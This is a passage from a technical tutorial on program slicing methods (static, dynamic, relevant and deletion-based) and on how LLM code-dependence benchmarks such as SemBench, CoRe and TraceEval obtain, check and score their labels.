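Their accurate method uses a dynamic dependence graph with one node for every step, so the graph grows with the length of the run. To save space, they merge executions of a line that lead back to the same set of lines. In the running program, every execution of line 9 leads back to lines 1, 4, 5 and 9, so one node is enough however often the loop repeats. Tip shows that the number of different dynamic slices can still grow exponentially with the size of a program.

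### What one run can establish

In the two slices for the sum, line 10 depends on line 7 when the input is 3 but not when it is 1. A dependence found in one run is a real dependence of the program, whereas one found by static analysis may not occur in any run. If a run lacks a dependence, though, a run on another input may still have it. A question with a dynamic label therefore has to state the input, whether a benchmark takes its labels from recorded runs or asks a model for a dynamic slice.

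Running the program on more inputs reveals more dependences. An input of 4 produces sixteen of the eighteen data dependences that can occur in the running program. The other two, of line 10 on line 2 and of line 11 on line 3, occur with an input of 0. For this reason, Beszédes, Faragó and colleagues combine the dynamic slices of many test cases in *Union Slices for Program Maintenance*. The combined slice is usually smaller than a static slice, but it depends on which tests are used and may not run as a program.

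### Lines that matter because they did not run

Suppose the programmer mistypes line 6 as `if i % 2 == 2:`, which is never true. For an input of 4, the program prints a sum of 0 instead of 6. The dynamic slice contains only lines 2 and 10, so it misses the mistake on line 6. Line 6 affected the result by preventing line 7 from running, but the record has no link for a line that did not run.

*Towards Locating Execution Omission Errors* (Zhang, Tallam and colleagues, 2007) gives a real example from the compression program gzip. A faulty line leaves a variable false, so the program skips an assignment to a flag and later writes the flag's old value, 0, to its output. Following the run's dependences back from the wrong output leads to the line that set the flag to 0, but not to the faulty line.

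Relevant slicing adds the missing links. According to Gyimóthy, Beszédes and Forgács, in *An Efficient Relevant Slicing Method for Debugging*, a relevant slice also includes statements that did not affect the variable but could have done so if they had been evaluated differently. Zhang and colleagues state the conditions precisely. A step that reads a variable potentially depends on a test if:

1. The test ran before the read.
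2. The read is not control dependent on the test.
3. The value that was read was set before the test.
4. Another definition could have reached the read if the test had gone the other way.

In the mistyped program, line 10 potentially depends on every execution of line 6, because line 7 would have run if the test had been true. It also potentially depends on the last test on line 5, because another pass through the loop might have reached line 7. The relevant slice is lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, which includes the mistake.

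The fourth condition needs static analysis, so relevant slicing also brings back the false dependences of static analysis. Earlier studies found that relevant slicing added few lines to a slice. Zhang and colleagues reply that line counts hide much of the growth. If a faulty test executes 100 times and only the last execution causes the failure, the slice may contain all 100 executions.

They instead rerun the program on the same input with the outcome of one test reversed, and check whether the read is affected. Reversing the test on line 6 in the second pass makes the mistyped program print 2, so the dependence is real. Reversing the last test on line 5 adds a pass with `i` equal to 5, but the sum stays 0, so the method rejects that dependence.

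Each check takes another run, so Zhang and colleagues do one only when the search for the error requires it. The new run may also take a different path, which makes it hard to tell which of its steps corresponds to the original read. They therefore match whole regions, each made up of a test and the steps it controls. If the new run takes too long, they assume there is no dependence. Reversing one test at a time can also miss an effect that appears only when two tests change.

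### Deleting lines and running the program again

Observation-based slicing does without a graph. Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2014), in *ORBS*, delete lines, run what is left, and keep the deletion if the values they are watching stay the same. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the original program on the chosen inputs and record the watched variable each time the program reaches the chosen line.
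2. Starting from the bottom, try to delete a line. If the result does not compile, try two neighbouring lines, then three.
3. Run the result. Keep the deletion if the recorded values match, and undo it otherwise.
4. Go through the program again until a full pass deletes nothing.

It starts at the bottom because a variable's definition usually comes before its uses, and it can remove the definition only after removing the uses.

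Suppose the input is 1 and the slice is for the sum that line 10 prints. The first pass deletes line 11 but keeps line 9, because without it the loop would never end and the run would hit a time limit. It then deletes line 8. Deleting line 7 alone would leave an empty `if`, which Python does not accept, so the pass deletes lines 6 and 7 together, and then line 3. Lines 5 and 9 are now next to each other, so the second pass can delete them together, followed by lines 4 and 1. Lines 2 and 10 remain, as in the dynamic slice.

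For the product with the same input, ORBS leaves only lines 3 and 11. Line 8 computed the value that line 11 printed, but it multiplied 1 by 1, so deleting it doesn't change the output.

| Slice | Sum, input 1 | Sum, input 3 | Product, input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 11 |
| Korel and Laski | 2, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 11 |
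| Agrawal and Horgan | 2, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11 |
| ORBS | 2, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 3, 11 |

ORBS's main advantage is that it works on any code that someone can edit, build and run. Binkley and colleagues sliced a small system in which Python code connects a Java program to a C program, and the slice covered all three languages. Libraries can stay as they are, because ORBS needs no model of what they do.

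The order of deletion can affect the answer, as a version of one of their examples shows:

```
a, b = 0, 0
a = 1
b = 1
x = 5 / (a + b)
print(x > 0)
```

Deleting either of the two middle assignments leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both causes a division by zero. Working from the bottom, ORBS deletes `b = 1` and keeps `a = 1`. Working from the top, it would delete the first line instead and then have to keep both middle assignments, because `a` or `b` would otherwise be undefined. The compiler, its settings, the operating system and the placement of braces can also change the slice. *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing* (2022) describes a version of ORBS that accepts a deletion only if the values match in several environments.

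The choice of inputs matters even more. *ORBS and the limits of static slicing* (2015), by the same team, acknowledges that a limited set of runs can only give a slice that is too small, because another input might need a deleted line. Judging a program's behaviour by its printed text causes further errors. *The Impact of Program Reduction on Automated Program Repair* (2024) describes a deletion that ORBS accepted because it changed the program's behaviour but not its printed error message.

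ORBS is also slow. Slicing a 310-line Python calendar program took 338 runs and removed 284 lines. Slicing two files of the Unix shell bash, 10,804 lines in total, took 42,793 compilations, 5,370 runs and almost six hours of processor time. Trying several deletions in parallel cut the waiting time by 70% to 82%. In the program repair study, the median slice took just over seven hours for one Java library and just under 34 hours for another.

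| | Static slice | Dynamic slice | Deletion-based slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | Includes every line that can affect the value on any input, if the graph is complete | Lists the lines that led to the value in one run | Gives the same watched values on the chosen inputs |
| What it costs | Building a graph once, then a quick walk for each slice | Recording the run and storing its steps | A build, and usually a run, for each attempted deletion |
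| What it gets wrong | Includes lines that never affect the value | Misses the effects of code that did not run | Drops lines whose effect did not show, and varies with order and environment |

### Working tools

For Java, Ahmed, Lis and Rubin (2021), in *Slicer4J*, provide a dynamic slicer that follows Agrawal and Horgan's method. It adds recording instructions to the compiled program, runs it, and walks back through the record. It handles programs with several threads and Java versions up to 9. An older dynamic slicer from Saarland University, JavaSlicer, supports only Java 6 and below. (It is not the static slicer of the same name in the earlier table of tools.)

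Ahmed and colleagues tested Slicer4J and JavaSlicer on seven programs of 9 to 44 lines. Slicer4J found all the expected lines in every program but included one extra line in each of two programs, while JavaSlicer missed lines in four. The extra lines came from Slicer4J's statically computed summaries of library methods, which assume that every path inside a method runs. Both tools also found the faulty lines in three larger projects, but Ahmed and colleagues had chosen bugs whose faulty lines ran, so this test gives little evidence about errors caused by missing code.

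*Slicer4D* (Badihi, Nourji and Rubin, 2024) adds dynamic slicing to the debugger of IntelliJ, a widely used Java editor. When an older version of a program still works, a slicer can also compare its run with the failing one. *CoReX* (Badihi and Rubin, 2026) did this for 286 real Java failures. The runs averaged 33,884 steps, of which CoReX marked an average of 665 as most important. The older run can also show steps that the failing version skipped, which helps with errors of omission.

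These tools do not slice Python, but ORBS does. It runs the program repeatedly, which is practical for a short Python function because each run is quick. ORBS produces a smaller program that prints the same values. To find the dependences themselves, one can record the function's steps and link them as in the first table of this section.

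## Getting labels and checking that they are right

A benchmark of dependence questions needs thousands of labels. A static analyser can label any number of programs with little effort, but it repeats its mistakes across programs. People can correct the analyser's labels, but this takes time. Running a program shows its behaviour only on the inputs used. Three recent benchmarks, SemBench, CoRe and TraceEval, each use one of these methods.

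Whichever way the labels are obtained, a "yes" is easier to justify than a "no". One chain of dependences, or one run, can show that a line affects another. To justify a "no", the labeller has to know that no chain exists, so one missed dependence can make many labels wrong. In the running example, a labeller who missed the dependence of line 5 on line 1 would conclude that the user's input affects nothing, and would mislabel all of lines 5 to 11.

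### Labels from analysis alone

SemBench (2026) has 15,404 yes/no questions about 1,000 C programs of 3 to 3,756 lines. About 2,000 of them ask whether the value of one variable depends on the value of another. The rest concern related properties, such as whether a loop can run or whether one function can end up calling another. The developers chose properties that software can label without human help, so the benchmark is easy to extend and anyone can reproduce its labels.

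SemBench's software labels data dependences with the crude scan described earlier. The scan links each use of a variable only to the latest definition above it, and it ignores uses in conditions and `print` statements, which leaves ten of the nineteen data dependences in the running program.

| Line | Variable it reads | Lines the value may come from | Line the scan records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | `s` | 2, 7 | 2 |
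| 7 | `i` | 4, 9 | 4 |
| 8 | `p` | 3, 8 | 3 |
| 8 | `i` | 4, 9 | 4 |
| 9 | `i` | 4, 9 | 4 |

The scan finds five of the ten and misses every loop-carried one. For the `i` on line 7 it gets the answer backwards. In every run that value comes from line 9, and the scan records only line 4. (These counts come from applying the published rule to the running program by hand, not from SemBench's developers.)

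SemBench's questions soften the problem because they name variables, not lines. A typical question would be whether the value of `s` depends on the value of `i`. For the running program, the scan gets all five pairs of variables right, since an earlier definition of the same variable stands in for the one it missed. It still fails if a function reads a variable above the only line that sets it, as in this C example:

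```
int last;

int f(int n) {
    int t = 0;
    int i = 1;
    while (i <= n) {
        t = last;
        last = i;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return t;
}
```

The variable `last` exists outside the function and starts at 0. In each pass after the first, `t` takes the value assigned to `last` in the previous pass, so `f(3)` returns 2. The scan reaches `t = last` before any definition of `last` inside the function, so it records no dependence. If SemBench draws its "no" questions from pairs without a recorded dependence, a model that traced this loop correctly would be marked wrong.

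The wording of the questions also doesn't match how the labels are computed. SemBench tells the model that `x` depends on `y` if the value of `x` "is determined by" the value of `y`. By that definition, `p` depends on `n` in the running program, since the product is the factorial of `n`. The scan doesn't record this dependence because no assignment to `p` reads `n`.

SemBench also includes questions about whether one statement, A, dominates another, B, meaning that the program cannot reach B without first running A. Its software compares the basic blocks that contain the two statements. Lines 2 and 3 of the running program are in the same block, so the comparison gives the same answer in both directions. But line 2 dominates line 3 and not the other way around, so one of the two labels would be wrong.

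### A question that does not match its label

Another group of SemBench questions asks whether a loop can "be skipped entirely". The labels come from an analysis in the LLVM compiler framework that computes the maximum number of iterations a loop can make. SemBench marks the loop as unreachable if that number is zero and as reachable otherwise.

The loop in the running program can be skipped, because the user may type 0. SemBench would label it "reachable", because its maximum number of passes is not zero. That label records only whether the loop *must* be skipped. If "reachable" is converted to "no" when the question is whether the loop *may* be skipped, SemBench marks the correct answer, "yes", as wrong.

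This could explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 84.50% on the loop questions and GPT-5 scored 64.53%, although GPT-5 did better in each of the other five categories. Working programs contain few loops that can never run, so most of these labels may be "no", and a model that nearly always answered "no" would score well. GPT-5 would lose points whenever it answered "yes" because some input skips the loop, but not on loops with fixed bounds, such as one that always makes ten passes.

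We cannot confirm this from the scores alone. If half of the labels were "yes", always answering "no" would score only 50%, and GPT-3.5's result would need another explanation. Examining GPT-5's wrong answers would test whether the mismatch is the cause. If it is, they should mostly be "yes" answers about loops whose bounds depend on input. GPT-5 should then come out ahead if the question instead asks whether the loop is certain never to run.

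### A draft and human reviewers

Xie and colleagues wanted more reliable labels for CoRe than program analysis alone could provide. Besides being limited by undecidability, existing analysers had practical drawbacks. Most work on a compiler's intermediate code, so their results describe the compiler's values instead of the variables in the source code. Most also target C, C++ and Java, and the team knew of no practical Python analyser that produced the dependences they needed.

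These objections apply more to SVF than to CodeQL and Joern, which work from source code. Joern's known errors on Python mostly involve indirect calls, and CoRe's functions call only library code, so Joern might at least have supplied a second draft for comparison.

CoRe uses 180 functions that programmers wrote for competition problems, 60 each in C/C++, Java and Python. They are 21 to 100 lines long. The team split lines that held several statements and excluded functions that call other functions in the same program or rely on global variables. These exclusions avoid most of the difficulties that calls create, which makes the labels more reliable but the programs less like ordinary software.

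The team labelled each function as follows:

1. They picked a target variable at random.
2. An analyser that they had built for the purpose drafted the target's direct data and control dependences, then those of each variable it had found, and so on back to the start of the function.
3. Two of the researchers, each with more than five years' experience of program analysis, checked the draft.
4. A third settled any disagreements.

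For the running program, with the `s` on line 7 as the target, the annotation would begin like this:

```
s 7:   data: s 2, s 7, i 4, i 9    control: i 6
i 6:   data: i 4, i 9              control: i 5, n 5
n 5:   data: n 1                   control: i 5, n 5
```

Lines 5 and 6 only read `n` and `i`, so CoRe flags such entries so that they don't count as definitions. Software can then derive indirect relations from the direct ones. These three rows are enough to show that information flows from the `n` on line 1 to the `s` on line 7, through the conditions on lines 5 and 6.

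The average function has 35 annotated variables with nearly four direct dependences each. Two reviewers each spent an average of 37 minutes per function, or 222 hours in total for the 180 functions. That is about 16 seconds per dependence, so the reviewers were probably checking the draft rather than working out each answer from scratch.

The reviewers agreed 87.5% of the time. Xie and colleagues do not specify whether this is the share of functions, variables or single dependences. If it is the share of variables, the reviewers differed on nearly 800 of the 6,306. The reviewers could also agree on a wrong label, because both worked from the same draft and could miss the same plausible mistake. The third researcher would then never see it.

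Even specialists miss indirect dependences. CoRe's prompts include worked examples, one of which lists the variables from which information flows into `summary` on the last line of a 17-line program. The printed answer has six entries, but tracing the program by hand gives thirteen. The answer leaves out every entry for `total`, `score`, `arr` and `val`, although `summary` is computed from `diff`, and `diff` from `total` and `score`. These examples are separate from the benchmark's labels, which software derived from the annotations, but a model that followed this one would leave out indirect sources, and its list would be scored as wrong.

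Hand-made labels have been wrong elsewhere too. While building TraceEval, Li and colleagues found errors in PyCG, an earlier collection of 112 Python programs with calls labelled by hand.

### Labels from recorded runs

TraceEval (May 2026), the benchmark of function calls by Li and colleagues, takes its labels from running 10,583 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, based on files from more than 1,600 open-source projects. Such files rarely run on their own, so GPT-5.4 wrote a driver for each that calls its functions with specific arguments, along with stand-ins for missing libraries. A tracer then recorded every call from one function to another. The team kept a program only if it ran without error, made at least two calls, and produced the same calls three times in a row. *CodeSense* (2025) also takes its labels from execution, using the tests of real projects.

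Every call in TraceEval's labels therefore happened, but a call missing from them might still happen in a different run. For example, the JavaScript function `parse_simple` calls `inherit` unless its arguments are a string and a list. The driver passes a string and a list, so the run never reaches `inherit`. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the call, and TraceEval marked it wrong.

That was fair, because the prompt asks which calls occur when the program runs, and the model sees the driver. But `parse_simple` can call `inherit` when it gets other arguments, so many of the "no" labels would be wrong if reused for questions about what the functions *can* do.

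The same applies to dependences. Three of the running example's data dependences do not occur in a run on an input of 4. Two of them occur on another input and one never occurs, but you can't tell which is which from the record of that run.

Running the code establishes what happened, but the same event can be written down in more than one way. In one Java program, a variable declared as a `Directory` holds a more specific type of object, a `ZipRODirectory`, during the run. The tracer recorded a call to the `ZipRODirectory` method, while Opus named the `Directory` method. In another program, Opus listed a class name when the program created an object of that class, which the tracer records differently or not at all. Li and colleagues attribute this second error to the output format rather than the model's reasoning.

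The programs may also be less realistic than they appear, because GPT-5.4 may have simplified some of the code that people wrote. The paper says that GPT-5.4 left the function bodies intact, but the prompt in its appendix was to rewrite the code in 15 to 40 lines, simplifying if necessary. Any simplification does not make the labels wrong, because the tracer runs the rewritten program.

### When the computed answer is yes and the true answer is no

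Podgurski and Clarke's 1990 paper, which introduced weak control dependence, also defined semantic dependence. Roughly, statement B is semantically dependent on statement A if changing what A computes could change what B does on some input. A chain of data and control dependences from A to B does not guarantee semantic dependence, as the earlier slicing example with `a` and `z` showed.

The simplest case is a calculation that cancels out:

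```
x = int(input())
y = x - x
```

Here `y` is 0 whatever the user types. The methods in the earlier sections all report that the second line depends on the first, because it reads `x`. *Characterizing Minimal Semantics-preserving Slices of predicate-linear, Free, Liberal Program Schemas* (2017) points out that slicing algorithms ignore what a program's functions and conditions mean.

*Abstract Program Slicing* (2016) proposes a dependence graph in which a line gets an edge from a variable only if changing the variable could change the line's result. Its example is the expression *w* + *y* + 2*x*² − *w*, whose value does not depend on *w*, so the slice can leave out the line that sets *w*. Tools can detect simple cancellations like this one, but no tool can detect every case where a variable has no effect.

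CoRe's own illustration of information flow contains another kind of false "yes":

```
1   x = 0
2   if x == 0:
3       y = 0
4   else:
5       y = 1
6   z = y + 1
```

Xie and colleagues count a flow from the `y` on line 5 to the `z` on line 6. But `x` is always 0, so line 5 never runs, and changing it to `y = 7` would leave `z` at 1. They also count a flow from the `x` on line 1 to `z`, and that one is real. If line 1 were `x = 1`, line 5 would run and `z` would be 2.

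CoRe would mark a model wrong if it noticed that line 5 never runs and answered "no" to the first of these questions. This is consistent with the prompt's rule that every condition can go either way. But a model that gives this answer may have understood the program and ignored the instruction.

The instruction covers branches but not arithmetic, so it does not settle whether `y` depends on `x` in `y = x - x`. CoRe's definition of direct data dependence requires the second line to read `x`, and it does. But the prompt then restates this requirement as the value of `y` relying on the value of `x`, which is false here. SemBench defines dependence as one value being determined by the other, which favours "no", but its scan would record "yes".

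Few programmers write `x - x`, but many leave a setting such as `debug = False` at the top of a file, which switches off every line that depends on it. Strong models are more likely than weak ones to notice this, so labels of this kind probably lower the strongest models' scores the most.

### A routine for checking labels

The labellers need a written convention before they start, because two tools or two people with different definitions will disagree even if neither makes a mistake. For the running program, it could settle these cases:

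| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does line 7 depend directly on line 4? | yes | every path in the control flow graph counts |
| Is line 10 control dependent on line 5? | no | loops are assumed to end |
| Is line 2 control dependent on line 1? | no | exceptions do not count |
| Does line 7 depend on itself? | yes | a value can pass from one execution to the next |
| If a line 12 were `y = p - p`, would it depend on line 8? | yes | reading a variable counts, even if the result never changes |

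Another convention might reverse any of these answers. What matters is that the labellers, the tools and the questions all use the same one.

**Comparing two independent tools** can expose wrong labels. For single functions, one tool could solve the equations for reaching definitions, and the other could be Joern or an analysis of code compiled without optimisation. The tools should not share a parser or the code that finds definitions, or they may make the same mistakes. Comparing SemBench's scan with the solution of the equations would have exposed all five missing dependences in the running program.

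You can test a "yes" label by changing the value that the source line sets, running the program again, and seeing whether the target changes. The table shows what the program prints for an input of 4 after various changes.

| Change | Printed sum | Printed product |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 24 |
| line 2 becomes `s = 1` | 7 | 24 |
| line 3 becomes `p = 2` | 6 | 48 |
| line 4 becomes `i = 0` | 6 | 0 |
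| line 4 becomes `i = 2` | 6 | 24 |
| line 4 becomes `i = 3` | 4 | 12 |

The changes to lines 2 and 3 confirm that line 2 affects the sum and line 3 affects the product. Line 4 is harder to check. Starting the loop at 2 changes neither result, because it skips only an odd number and a multiplication by 1. Starting it at 0 changes the product but not the sum, and starting it at 3 changes both. A lack of effect is therefore weak evidence for a label unless the tester has tried several changes and several inputs. The tester should discard runs that crash or exceed a time limit, since these show little about the value in question.

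These runs show that one line influences another, but not whether it does so directly. Line 4 affects the sum on line 10 only through other lines, so the last row of the table does not show that line 10 depends directly on line 4. To check a direct data dependence, the tester can record a run and see which line set the value that the target line read. To check a control dependence, the tester can reverse the outcome of a condition during the run and see whether the target line still runs.

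Running the program can also show that a "no" label about information flow is wrong, because information flows between two lines if changing one ever changes the value at the other. The same test cannot refute a "no" label about data dependence alone, because the influence may pass through a condition, as the user's input does on its way to the product.

People should review every label on which the tools disagree and every "yes" that no run confirmed. They should decide on their own answer before seeing the tools' answers, so that those do not sway them. If they cannot settle a case under the written convention, it is better to drop the question.

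They should also check a random sample of the labels on which the tools agree, since tools can share a mistake, as the two call graphs for asciinema did. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen labels and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

The error rate matters because it limits what a score can show. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a share *a* of yes/no questions, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random. Its measured score will be:

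```
a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e
```

If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. Random errors bring scores closer together but keep the models in the same order. Errors concentrated on questions that only a careful reader gets right can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one.

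## Writing the questions and scoring the answers

Testers can write four forms of question from one dependence graph. The table shows each form applied to the sum that line 10 of the running program prints.

| Form | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Can line 9 affect what line 10 prints? | yes |
| Trace | Which chain of direct dependences leads from line 1 to line 10? | 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, or either of two others |
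| List of sources | Which lines can affect what line 10 prints? | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| Slice | Which of the program's lines, kept as a smaller program, still print the sum? | the eight-line slice |

### What each form can detect

A yes/no question tests one relation at a time, so a tester can compare, for example, loop-carried dependences with other kinds. But a model that guesses will get about half the answers right, and a correct answer gets full marks even if the reasoning behind it is bad. A model might answer that line 9 affects the sum just because that line is in the same loop as the addition, in which case it would give the same answer for line 8.

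Traces are much harder to guess. A chain that runs down the page from line 1 to line 10 can include any combination of lines 2 to 9, which gives 256 possible chains, and only one is correct. Two more correct traces pass through line 9 and go back up the loop: 1, 5, 9, 7, 10 and 1, 5, 9, 6, 7, 10. A scorer should check each link against the graph, because comparing the answer with one stored trace would reject the other correct traces.

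CoRe combines the two forms by asking whether a dependence exists and, if so, asking for a trace. Xie and colleagues found that models said yes more often in this format than when asked only for a yes or no, so scores from the combined and yes/no formats are not interchangeable.

Asking for all the sources reveals omissions that a few yes/no questions could miss. The program has ten lines besides line 10, which makes 1,024 possible lists of sources, so a guess will almost never be exactly right, though it can still earn a lot of partial credit under some measures.

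Asking for the slice as code tests copying as well as analysis. *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (Shahandashti, Mohajer and colleagues, 2024) used this form with Java programs. *SLICEFORMER* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model replaced the variable name `codepoint` with `keta`, and another repeated parts of an expression until it made no sense. A scorer who compares text marks such answers wrong even if the model chose the right lines. A program may also contain the same line twice, so the text may not show which one the model means. Asking for line numbers avoids both problems.

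Running the model's slice is not enough to check it, because the whole program also prints the right sum and would pass. Line 1 followed by `print((n // 2) * (n // 2 + 1))` would pass too, since it gives the right sum for every input of 0 or more, but it is not a slice of the original.

### Wording the question

The question writer has to specify whether indirect dependences and control dependences count. Line 10 has two, four or seven correct sources, depending on this choice. Any examples in the prompt have to follow the same convention.

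Like the `summary` example in the previous section, one of CoRe's data dependence examples leaves out indirect sources, although they count under the prompt's instructions. It lists only `arr` and `i` as sources for `temp`, but the example before it lists five sources for the same `arr`.

The direction of the relation can also confuse readers. CoRe asks "Does (`i`,4) have data dependence over (`s`,7)?", meaning that `i` on line 4 affects `s` on line 7, and the correct answer is yes. A reader who takes "have dependence over" to mean "depend on" would answer no, since nothing on line 7 affects line 4. The prompt defines the phrase, but it is easy to reverse. Xie and colleagues reverse it themselves in their annotation rules, where they describe variables that do not affect the target as not "dependent on the target". The wording "Can A affect B?" is much harder to misread.

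Some conventions are easy to leave unstated. CoRe's prompt for control dependence does not say whether endless loops count. The model has to work it out from an example in which the line after a `while` loop runs whatever the loop condition is. A question about the running program could settle all these points directly:

```
Assume that every condition can be true or false, that every
loop ends, and that no line raises an error. Count indirect
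effects, including effects on whether a line runs.
```

Which lines can affect the value that line 10 prints?
Leave out line 10 itself. Answer with line numbers only.
```

If the question concerns variables, "the value that line 7 gives to `s`" avoids the ambiguity of "`s` on line 7".

### Choosing what to ask about

Questions with the answer "no" are useful only if "yes" is tempting. Suppose the target is the value that line 7 gives to `s`, and the question concerns data dependence. Three definitions in the running program are not sources:

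- `p` on line 8 is next to the target, in the same loop, and its line also reads `i`.
- `p` on line 3 stands between two real sources, lines 2 and 4.
- `n` on line 1 affects the sum, but only through the loop condition.

For the last of these, the answer is "no" for data dependence but "yes" for information flow, so a tester who uses the same pairs for both kinds of question has to compute the labels separately for each.

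CoRe chooses its "no" questions in a similar way. It first takes variables that appear above the target but do not affect it. If there are too few, it adds variables that appear below the target in the same loop. For control dependence, it uses only lines that contain conditions, such as line 6 when the target is line 9. Line 9 comes after the `if` but runs whether or not the condition is true.

This order of preference may make the source's position a clue to the answer. Real loop-carried sources often appear below their targets, but CoRe uses "no" examples with the source below only when it runs out of others. If most questions with the source below the target have the answer "yes", a model could raise its score by always answering "yes" to them. Testers can check for this by comparing the share of "yes" labels when the source is below the target with the share when it is above.

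The choice of targets matters too. For each function and each type of dependence, CoRe picks up to five targets, then writes up to five "yes" and five "no" questions about each one. It picks targets at random but rejects some of them:

- For data dependence, a target needs a chain of at least two steps leading to it, or a source with a different variable name.
- For control dependence, a target must be at the end of a chain of at least two conditions. In the running program only line 7 qualifies.
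- For information flow, a target must meet the data dependence rule, and a condition must control the target or one of its data sources.

CoRe also avoids testing the same chains repeatedly. If it has already picked `s` on line 7, it will not pick `i` on line 9, because every trace to that `i` continues to `s`. It could still pick `p` on line 8. For control dependence, it rejects a target if the nearest two levels of conditions above it overlap with those of an earlier target. It checks only two levels because a single outer loop often controls most of a function and would otherwise rule out nearly every other target.

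To test whether these rules make the questions harder, Xie and colleagues also drew 400 information-flow questions at random and gave them to Claude 3.5. Its rate of correct traces was 2 to 6 percentage points higher on the random questions, depending on the programming language, and its F1 score was 1 to 3 points higher. Some of the F1 difference could come from a different share of "yes" labels.

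### Scoring a list

Suppose a model answers the question about line 10 with lines 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The true sources are lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The model found four of the seven, added line 8 by mistake, and missed the lines that keep the loop running.

**Precision** is the share of the reported sources that are real, here 4 out of 5. **Recall** is the share of the real sources that the model reported, here 4 out of 7. F1 combines them:

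```
F1 = 2 × correct / (reported + real)
   = 2 × 4 / (5 + 7)
   = 0.667
```

Exact match gives 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so this answer gets 0.

Studies of slicing also report dependence accuracy, which Yadavally, Li and colleagues (2024) define as the number of correctly predicted dependences divided by the number of actual ones. *SLICET5* (2025) applies the same ratio to statements. This measure is a form of recall, so extra lines do not lower the score, and a model that returns the whole program scores 100%. In one of Yadavally and colleagues' experiments, a model reached 92.24% dependence accuracy for backward slices, but only 43.21% of its slices matched exactly.

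The table compares the model's answer with one that lists all ten other lines. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of real sources that the answer includes and the share of non-source lines that it leaves out.

| Measure | Lines 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 | All ten other lines |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 70% |
| Recall, or dependence accuracy | 57% | 100% |
| F1 | 67% | 82% |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
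| Balanced accuracy | 62% | 50% |

The useless answer gets the highest F1 because seven of the ten lines are sources. Yadavally and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only examples with a ratio of statements inside the slice to statements outside it between 0.3 and 0.7. The running example has eight lines inside and three outside, so it would not qualify.

Another weakness of exact match is that longer lists are harder to get completely right. CoRe's targets average 4.0 sources for control dependence, 7.7 for data dependence and 17.0 for information flow. A model that finds each source 95% of the time, independently of the others, and never adds a wrong one would match about 81%, 67% and 42% of lists of these lengths. A lower exact match score for information flow therefore does not by itself show that a model understands it less well. Reporting precision and recall alongside exact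 match makes it easier to tell whether list length explains the lower score.

### Scoring a trace

CoRe sorts the links in a trace into three kinds. A valid link is a direct dependence. A gap link joins two points connected only through other steps, and an invalid link joins two points with no connection in that direction. If a model gives the trace 1, 5, 7, 10 for the running example, the link from 5 to 7 is a gap, because it skips line 6. If it gives 1, 5, 8, 10, the link from 8 to 10 is invalid, because the product never affects the sum. Both traces are wrong, but the first only leaves out a step, while the second includes a dependence that does not exist.

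Xie and colleagues define the correct trace rate as the share of all the traces a model gives in which every link is valid, but their published figures do not fit this definition. A correct trace can exist only where there is a dependence, so under this definition the rate could not exceed the model's precision. On data dependence in C and C++, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rate of 92.75% and a precision of 81.01%.

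The figures fit if the rate is the number of correct traces as a share of all questions whose answer is yes, which would be 64 out of 69. On that reading, a missed dependence counts as a failed trace, but tracing a nonexistent dependence does not lower the rate, so the rate should appear next to precision.

### What guessing earns

In CoRe's yes/no questions, F1 counts only "yes" answers and "yes" labels. A "no" that the model gets right does not add to the score. This makes always answering yes a surprisingly good strategy. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that it gives the highest expected F1 for anyone who cannot tell the questions apart. van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, propose the best score available to such a guesser as a minimum that any real model should beat. For F1 it is:

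```
2 × yes labels / (yes labels + all questions)
```

CoRe Lite, the smaller version of the benchmark, has 1,584 questions, of which 739 have the answer yes. The table shows what three kinds of guessing would earn on it. (These percentages are calculations from the published counts, not results that Xie and colleagues report.)

| Type | Yes labels | F1, always yes | F1, yes to a random half | Accuracy, always the commoner answer |
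|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dependence | 209 of 590 | 52% | 41% | 65% |
| Control dependence | 239 of 489 | 66% | 49% | 51% |
| Information flow | 291 of 505 | 73% | 54% | 58% |
| All questions | 739 of 1,584 | 64% | 48% | 53% |

An F1 of 75% is therefore far above guessing for data dependence and barely above it for information flow.

A model can even score below the guesser while being much better at telling yes cases from no cases. Qwen3 235B has an F1 of 69.5% on information flow, compared with 73% for always answering yes. Its published precision and recall imply that it answered yes to only 164 of the 505 questions and was right on 158 of them, so it missed many real flows but reported very few false ones. Its balanced accuracy is about 76%, while any guesser's is 50% on average.

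F1 scores are also hard to compare across types of dependence, because they depend on the share of "yes" labels, which differs by type. A model that detects 90% of real dependences and wrongly answers yes to 20% of the other questions, on every type, would have an F1 of 79% on CoRe Lite's data dependence questions and 88% on its information flow questions. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes calibrated F1, which removes this effect by calculating the score as if the share of "yes" labels were some fixed value. If that value is half, the model would score 86% on both types, and a model that always answers yes would score 67%.

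Balanced accuracy is simpler and has the same advantage. Reporting it alongside precision and recall shows both how well a model tells yes cases from no cases and whether it leans towards one answer.

### Running the test

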